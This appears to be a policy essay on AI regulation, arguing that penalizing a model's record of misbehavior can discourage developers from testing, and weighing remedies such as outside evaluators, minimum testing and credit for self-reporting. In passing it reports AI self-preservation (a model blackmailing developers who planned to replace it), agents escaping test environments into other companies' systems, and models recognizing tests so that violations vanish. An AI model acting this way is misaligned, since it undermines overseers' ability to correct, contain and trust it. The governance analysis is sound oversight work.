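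Liability law offers a useful comparison because some of its rules make companies pay for harm without penalizing them for knowing about the danger. The standard treatment is *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes it as showing that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It would owe the same amount whether or not it knew about the danger, so it can only gain by finding out and choosing its precautions accordingly. Under negligence rules, a company pays only if it was less careful than the law required, and whether it acquires the right amount of information depends on how the rule treats the decision to become informed.

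By the same reasoning, a burden that depends on a record can leave a developer worse off for finding a flaw. A developer free to do as it liked would never lose by finding one, because if the repair cost more than hL, it could release the model anyway and be no worse off than if it had never looked. The rule is meant to take that option away. L may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else, since a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

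Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that Shavell's result applies only when a company's own investigation doesn't change its chance of getting caught. In practice, an investigation produces documents and witnesses. A disgruntled employee can leak the findings, and a court can order even loyal employees to testify. An AI developer that tests its model thoroughly creates logs of the model misbehaving, which a regulator or litigant might later obtain.

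Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when companies can insure themselves against liability, learning about a risk can leave them worse off. A company that learns its business is dangerous faces higher costs from then on, while one that doesn't know can buy insurance that covers it whether the business is dangerous or not.

These are models of how a company would behave if it cared only about money and calculated correctly. They show that the incentive is real, but not how strongly actual companies respond to it.

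### What happened when regulators rewarded self-reporting

American environmental regulators tried to make it less costly for companies to find their own violations. Companies can often check their plants more cheaply and effectively than inspectors can, but the checks take a great deal of work. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities. In several well-known cases, including one involving Coors in Colorado, companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were producing illegal emissions. They told the regulators, who might never have noticed, and received substantial fines.

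After companies complained, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. An EPA fine has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes away whatever the company gained from it. Under the revised policy of 2000, the EPA waives the first part entirely if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. If the company meets the other conditions but finds the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm. The EPA therefore lowered D for minor violations, but not to zero.

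The agency considered the policy a success. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico noted that in one batch of 600 violations the EPA had publicized, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. They then compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency had found by its usual methods between 1994 and 1999.

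| | Violations found by standard enforcement | Violations disclosed under the Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything else, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

The fines that the EPA proposed before any reduction, a rough measure of severity, were also lower for the self-reported violations. Leniency evidently drew many reports of paperwork offenses and few of serious ones. This must be partly because the policy excludes violations that might cause serious harm. The figures also can't distinguish companies that avoided looking for illegal emissions from companies that looked, fixed what they found and didn't report it.

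The AI equivalent would be a developer that readily reports when a model retries a blocked command but never when one tries to disguise its actions. A long list of disclosed incidents is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing unless some of them are serious.

Other research on the same policy is more encouraging. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) found that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act gave less scrutiny to facilities that had disclosed a violation, and that those facilities' compliance later improved. In the final version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they also reported better environmental performance and concluded that the facilities seemed to deserve the lighter scrutiny. However, the facilities had chosen to disclose, so some may already have been improving.

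In a 2008 draft, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with a history of problems. This bears on the case for treating a record as evidence, because regulators learned something from a voluntary disclosure by a facility they already had reason to trust, but apparently not much from one by a facility they didn't. It might therefore be a mistake to extend leniency for self-reporting to a developer that keeps having to report violations.

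Toffel and Short summarize the few earlier studies as finding that companies are most likely to report their own violations when they fear getting caught, for example after a recent inspection. This fits the simple model, in which a higher h makes ignorance and silence worse options for a company. It also suggests that leniency works best when there is a serious chance that somebody else will find the violation.

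Aviation is the other often-cited example. Since 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged pilots and others to report safety problems to NASA, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that the person reports promptly. This is a plausible model for AI because an organization can learn about near misses before a crash happens. But the evidence that it works is weaker than its reputation suggests. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that neither agency had a formal national program to evaluate its overall effectiveness. Even a large number of reports wouldn't show how many were made because of the promised leniency.

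### Reactions to AI developers' disclosures

In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a test scenario its own model, Claude Opus 4, had blackmailed developers who planned to replace it, and the finding spread widely. One reader complained in an online discussion that for all the "hype", Anthropic's safety document contained only several lines about the blackmail. Stein-Perlman, who had written the post under discussion, replied that the document spent 30 pages on alignment and that Anthropic presumably hadn't expected the blackmail to attract so much attention.

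If he is right, Anthropic learned that a single test result could dominate the coverage of a new model, while companies that hadn't run such a test attracted no comparable headlines. That is a motive to run fewer such tests or to describe them more blandly. A few forum comments can't establish how the public as a whole reacted, let alone how the reaction affected Anthropic's plans, but the company's next visible step was to publish a separate study of this kind of behavior.

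Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, reports that in September OpenAI also described six further cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorized behavior and promised to publish such reports regularly. The headline shows one drawback of such disclosure, because it adds the six incidents to the breach. Transformer's criticism of GPT-6 Astra likewise drew partly on weaknesses that OpenAI had admitted in its own system card, so a developer that admitted less would have given its critics less material.

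OpenAI's decision to publish is only weak evidence that bad publicity has no effect. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to investigate, and METR and Redwood Research had already examined the intrusion. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that other incidents might come out anyway. Like the companies that reported themselves to the EPA after an inspection, it disclosed when staying silent was unusually risky.

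Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some outside testers now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Testing has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each to build one of the harder hacking tests he had been asked for.

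A shorter test is less likely to catch a flaw. Suppose 15 days of testing catch 90% of flaws, and each day has the same chance of catching a flaw that is still undiscovered. Three days, the time Apollo Research had to test Astra, would then catch only 37%. If the prior probability of a flaw is 20%, a clean result leaves a 2.4% chance of a flaw after 15 days and a 13.6% chance after three. An assessor should adjust for the length of the test, whatever the developer's reasons for keeping it short.

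Axios attributes the short testing time to the pace of releases, the cost of computing and the voluntary nature of the arrangement. None of the testers quoted accuses a developer of cutting their time for fear of what they would find. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies don't have to let them in. He sees the short deadlines and limited access as consequences of that. A developer that wanted to avoid a record could therefore easily give outsiders less time and blame the schedule, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that was the real reason.

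This evidence shows that developers have a motive to test less and, with outside testing, a convenient way to do it, but not that any developer has tested less because it feared what it would find. The clearest evidence of that would be a company dropping a kind of test after an embarrassing result, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both added tests for failures they had missed.

However, these two companies did not face a stricter standard for models with a record, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do under one. They are also among the developers that publish the most about their failures. A company that had quietly stopped looking for dangerous behavior would have no incidents to report and no reason to announce that it had stopped, so its models would appear to outsiders to have a clean record.

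## Rules that could keep developers looking

A regulator that holds a model's record against it must avoid treating barely tested models as safe, and must leave developers better off finding a flaw than missing it. Several rules could help, and some work much better together than alone.

### A minimum of testing for every model

A regulator could require a minimum amount of testing and place an extra burden on any model that hasn't had it, such as a delay, a cap on the number of users or constant monitoring. In the earlier example, where 20% of new models were flawed, thorough testing under the stricter standard cost the developer $9 million on average, not counting the tests themselves. If the tests cost another $1 million, the developer has a reason to test only if the burden on an untested model would cost it more than $10 million. The burden has to be heavier when flaws rarely come to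 light. If an undetected flaw has a 10% chance of surfacing instead of 30%, the break-even point rises to $28 million.

Requiring more evidence after weak tests doesn't have to be a penalty, since an assessor already has reason to want it. But it is hard to find out how weak the tests were. One way is to train a known flaw into copies of a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and count how many of them the developer's testers catch. If they catch 18 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 90% of such flaws. But the true figure could plausibly be as low as 68%, in which case a model that passed would have a 7.4% chance of being flawed instead of 2.4%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

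A waiting period is a cruder kind of minimum. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that American law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. A required wait doesn't force developers to test, but it reduces the extra delay they face if they find a flaw. If every model has to wait two months anyway, a repair that takes six weeks adds no delay.

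Rules that apply to every developer also reduce how much a careful developer loses to its rivals. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued for common standards for this reason, citing the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause.

A fixed minimum is fairly easy to game. A developer can run the required number of tests on tasks its model is almost certain to pass, or train the model on similar tasks beforehand. Even an honest developer has no reason to do more than the minimum, unless the burden keeps falling as the developer puts more effort into detection.

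The incentive would be worse if meeting the minimum protected the developer from lawsuits. In the example, a flaw that surfaced after release cost the developer $500 million. If compliance cut that to $200 million, missing a flaw would cost $60 million on average, less than the $100 million it would cost to find it even under the ordinary standard. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem. InfoCom reports that developers who met the new requirements would still be liable for harm under existing law.

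OpenAI already counts missing evidence against a model, but only when judging what the model can do. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under an equivalent rule for propensities, developers would presume that a model tends to break out of its test environment until good tests had made that unlikely.

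### Testing by outsiders

Outside testing helps with both problems, at least for the tests that outsiders run. If someone else decides how long and how hard to test a model, the developer's fear of giving the model a record doesn't affect that decision. The assessor also learns how thorough the tests were.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. An evaluator who is there all year can see more than one who tests a nearly finished model for a few days, including early results and abandoned experiments, and might notice if the company dropped a kind of test after an embarrassing result.

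In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

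A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, or steer them away from awkward projects. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, as well as tests run by government agencies or licensed third parties. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe.

Evaluators might still be lenient with a company that pays them or decides whether to renew their access, and those who share an office with a development team for a year may gradually adopt its views. A regulator could reduce both risks by assigning the evaluators itself, rotating them between companies and paying them from a fund that every developer contributes to.

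Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would have little reason to be lenient unless they agreed to go easy on each other, but they would have reason to exaggerate their findings and could learn trade secrets. Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust questions. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, since this might protect them from competitors.

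### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own organization, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

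李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the authority's intended work, which is to support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some of the planners doubt that the center has enough resources.

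Accreditation and common reporting rules would make it easier to compare how hard two companies had looked. But 李 reports that the planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. If membership is voluntary, the careless company in the earlier example could stay out. Members would also write the standards for judging their own violations, and without government oversight it isn't clear who could stop them from making those standards lenient.

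### Credit for finding a flaw first

A regulator could be more lenient about a flaw that the developer finds and reports before release than about one that someone else finds. In the earlier example, finding a flaw cost the developer $200 million under the stricter standard, and $100 million of that came from the tighter threshold. If the regulator waived the tighter threshold for self-reported flaws, finding a flaw would cost $100 million, while a flaw that surfaced after release would still cost $600 million, including the effect of the record.

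Suppose also that outsiders test every model before release and catch 60% of the flaws that a developer leaves in place. Each flaw they catch costs the developer the full $200 million. The table shows how much the developer gains by finding a flaw itself instead of leaving it in place.

| Chance that a flaw nobody catches before release surfaces | Stricter standard alone | With credit for self-reporting | With outside testers | With both |
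|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | –$140 million | –$40 million | –$56 million | $44 million |
| 30% | –$20 million | $80 million | –$8 million | $92 million |
| 90% | $340 million | $440 million | $136 million | $236 million |

Outside testers alone make it less attractive for a developer to avoid looking for flaws, but they can't make looking worthwhile where it wasn't before, because the developer loses the same amount from a flaw found before release, whoever finds it. Credit alone fails for the flaws that are least likely to surface. With both, every row shows the developer gaining by looking. These numbers are invented, and the result would change if outsiders caught very few flaws. For flaws with a 10% chance of surfacing, the result holds only if outsiders catch at least a little under 30% of those the developer leaves.

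A model that broke out of its test environment is equally likely to be flawed whoever reported it, so a developer that reports its own model should still have to supply the extra evidence. In return for the report, the regulator can safely reduce only what it added as a deterrent, such as a fine or a tighter threshold. A regulator that applies one threshold to every model and imposes no fines has no deterrent to waive, so it would have to offer something else, such as a faster review or help paying for tests.

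Developers could get credit for reporting trivial violations while staying quiet about serious ones, as companies did under the EPA's Audit Policy. They could also wait to report until a victim was about to go public. A regulator could give credit only for reports made within a few days of discovery and before anyone outside the developer has raised the matter. It would need reliable logs to check when the developer discovered the violation. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants the transcripts for investigating incidents, but storing them this way would also make it harder for a developer to misstate when it discovered a violation.

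A violation that a developer catches in testing is a kind of near miss, and other industries' rules on near misses offer partial precedents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites international aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that use near misses to assess risk.

Australia may adopt something similar for AI. The government ordered a review after an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal. On November 10, 2026, it accepted the review's 18 recommendations, including one to explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law that the government announced the same day. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation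 and notify the government rapidly of incidents, with "significant penalties" for those that don't comply. But the announcement didn't address whether the government could use a developer's incident reports against it. If it can, mandatory reporting would make finding a flaw riskier for developers, and they might look less.

### Consequences that depend on severity and setting

A developer has less to fear from its own tests if the rules penalize a violation in a sealed test environment much less than the same violation outside one. Some of this difference is justified anyway, because a violation in a test designed to tempt the model is weaker evidence of a flaw than one in an ordinary task.

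Many incidents don't fit either category. The Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's incidents began in internal tests and ended in other companies' systems. A rule that gave less weight to anything that happened "in testing" would apply to some of the most serious violations on record, and developers could qualify for it by describing risky work as a test. A better rule would depend on whether the model affected anyone outside the test.

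Attempts are another difficult case. OpenAI's training guidelines provide for stronger responses as incidents become more severe. thezvi wants the guidelines to count an attempt as an incident even if it was blocked or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. This is right for judging the model, because a model that tried to break out and was stopped has shown much the same propensity as one that escaped. But a fine for the attempt would penalize a developer whose containment worked.

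The regulator could decide separately how much extra evidence to require and whether to penalize the developer. The extra evidence would depend on what the violation revealed about the model, so a serious attempted violation in a sandbox could require much more of it. The penalty would depend on the harm done and how careless the developer had been, so the same attempt might bring no penalty. Developers would still have to pay for the extra evidence, but they wouldn't be fined just for discovering the problem.

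Gomez and colleagues developed a detailed scheme for sorting incidents, but it is meant for deciding when governments should coordinate internationally, not when a model may return to use. The scheme uses eight criteria to sort each incident into one of three responses: escalate, alert or discard. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, lead to escalation even if nobody has been hurt. When the team tried the scheme on ten incidents, a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent led only to an alert.

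If a scheme is based on severity, developers have an incentive to report one large problem as many small ones. To prevent this, Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they share a root cause, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with computer failures. Grouping incidents could matter a great deal for AI agents. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. Most of these may be minor on their own, but a thousand with the same cause would be strong evidence of a propensity.

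### Results from before and after a repair

A developer that retrains a model could report the model's results on the same tests before and after. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal about safeguards against misuse. Developers would test what a model can do without its safety measures, and then whether the measures work. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally risky from a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, on which both scored 70% to 75%. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on that test, while o1 complied with less than 15%.

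Bowen and colleagues don't discuss repaired propensities, but for those a result from before the repair would have an extra benefit. It shows that the test can detect the flaw, which makes later clean results more credible, so a bad record is partly an advantage to the company. Suppose a thorough company's model breaks out in 40 of 100 runs before its repair and in none afterwards, while a careless company's model has a clean result on a test that has never caught anything. If there is an even chance that the careless company's test can't detect the flaw, its clean result can at best halve the odds that the model has the flaw, which would lower a 20% probability to about 11%.

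The fall in violations from 40 to zero could still mean the model has learned to recognize the test. The developer should also report how often the model seemed aware of being tested, before and after the repair. If violations disappear while signs of awareness increase, the assessor should give the improvement less credit. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines already call for tracking test recognition and setting levels at which it blocks further progress.

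A developer could make a repair look better than it is by choosing the tests after seeing the results, or by comparing the repaired model with an unusually bad early version. An assessor can prevent both by choosing the tests and the comparison version before the repair begins. The assessor should keep some of the tests secret until the repair ends, because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass them.

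These reports would also expose a thorough developer to bad headlines about its model's worst results. The developer might sensibly give the assessor the full figures and publish only a summary.

OpenAI has had published rules for somewhat similar reports since April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes separate reports on what a model can do and on how well its safeguards work. Neither subject includes whether retraining changed what the model tends to do.

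### What current policies and laws require

In its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asks for more work after an incident. According to thezvi's outline, developers should investigate it, look for the root cause, write a postmortem and disclose it publicly. Each training run also needs approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines don't set a stricter threshold, though the extra work resembles a demand for more evidence. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of models, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. Nobody outside the company enforces the guidelines, so there is no outside penalty for failing to look for dangerous behavior.

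OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI can take past incidents into account when assessing a model's risk, and it documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might undermine that conclusion. A violation could plausibly undermine it and force the company to reconsider. But the limit on acceptable risk is the same whether or not the model has a record of dangerous behavior.

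*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has a capability threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on its record. Anthropic publishes risk reports that give outsiders some idea of how hard it has looked, but it can change its own policy.

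California's SB 53 and New York's very similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that skips a test breaks the law if it promised to run it, but may not if it made no such promise, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise less. As the guide describes them, neither law requires extra evidence about a model that has misbehaved before.

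SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Gomez and colleagues found that most categories of incident apply only after actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights doesn't count unless it leads to death, injury or property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so running such a test doesn't create a reportable incident. This sensibly avoids discouraging developers from looking for deception, but the official list of incidents will omit much of what they find.

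The EU comes closer to penalizing developers for not looking. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how signatories can comply. A provider that never examined whether its model might escape its control would struggle to show that it had done the assessment. The Act isn't explicit about whether this duty covers models used only inside a company. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, but the Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm, so an escape that caused none might not qualify. As with the American laws, published accounts of the code describe no extra burden of proof for a model with a record of dangerous behavior.

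New American legislation may depend on the next Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, although the White House may oppose it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals on November 30. Amodei would let the government stop a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI would base its first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, A News reports. Under either proposal, a model that had broken out of its test environment would apparently face the same limit as an equally capable model that nobody had caught doing so.
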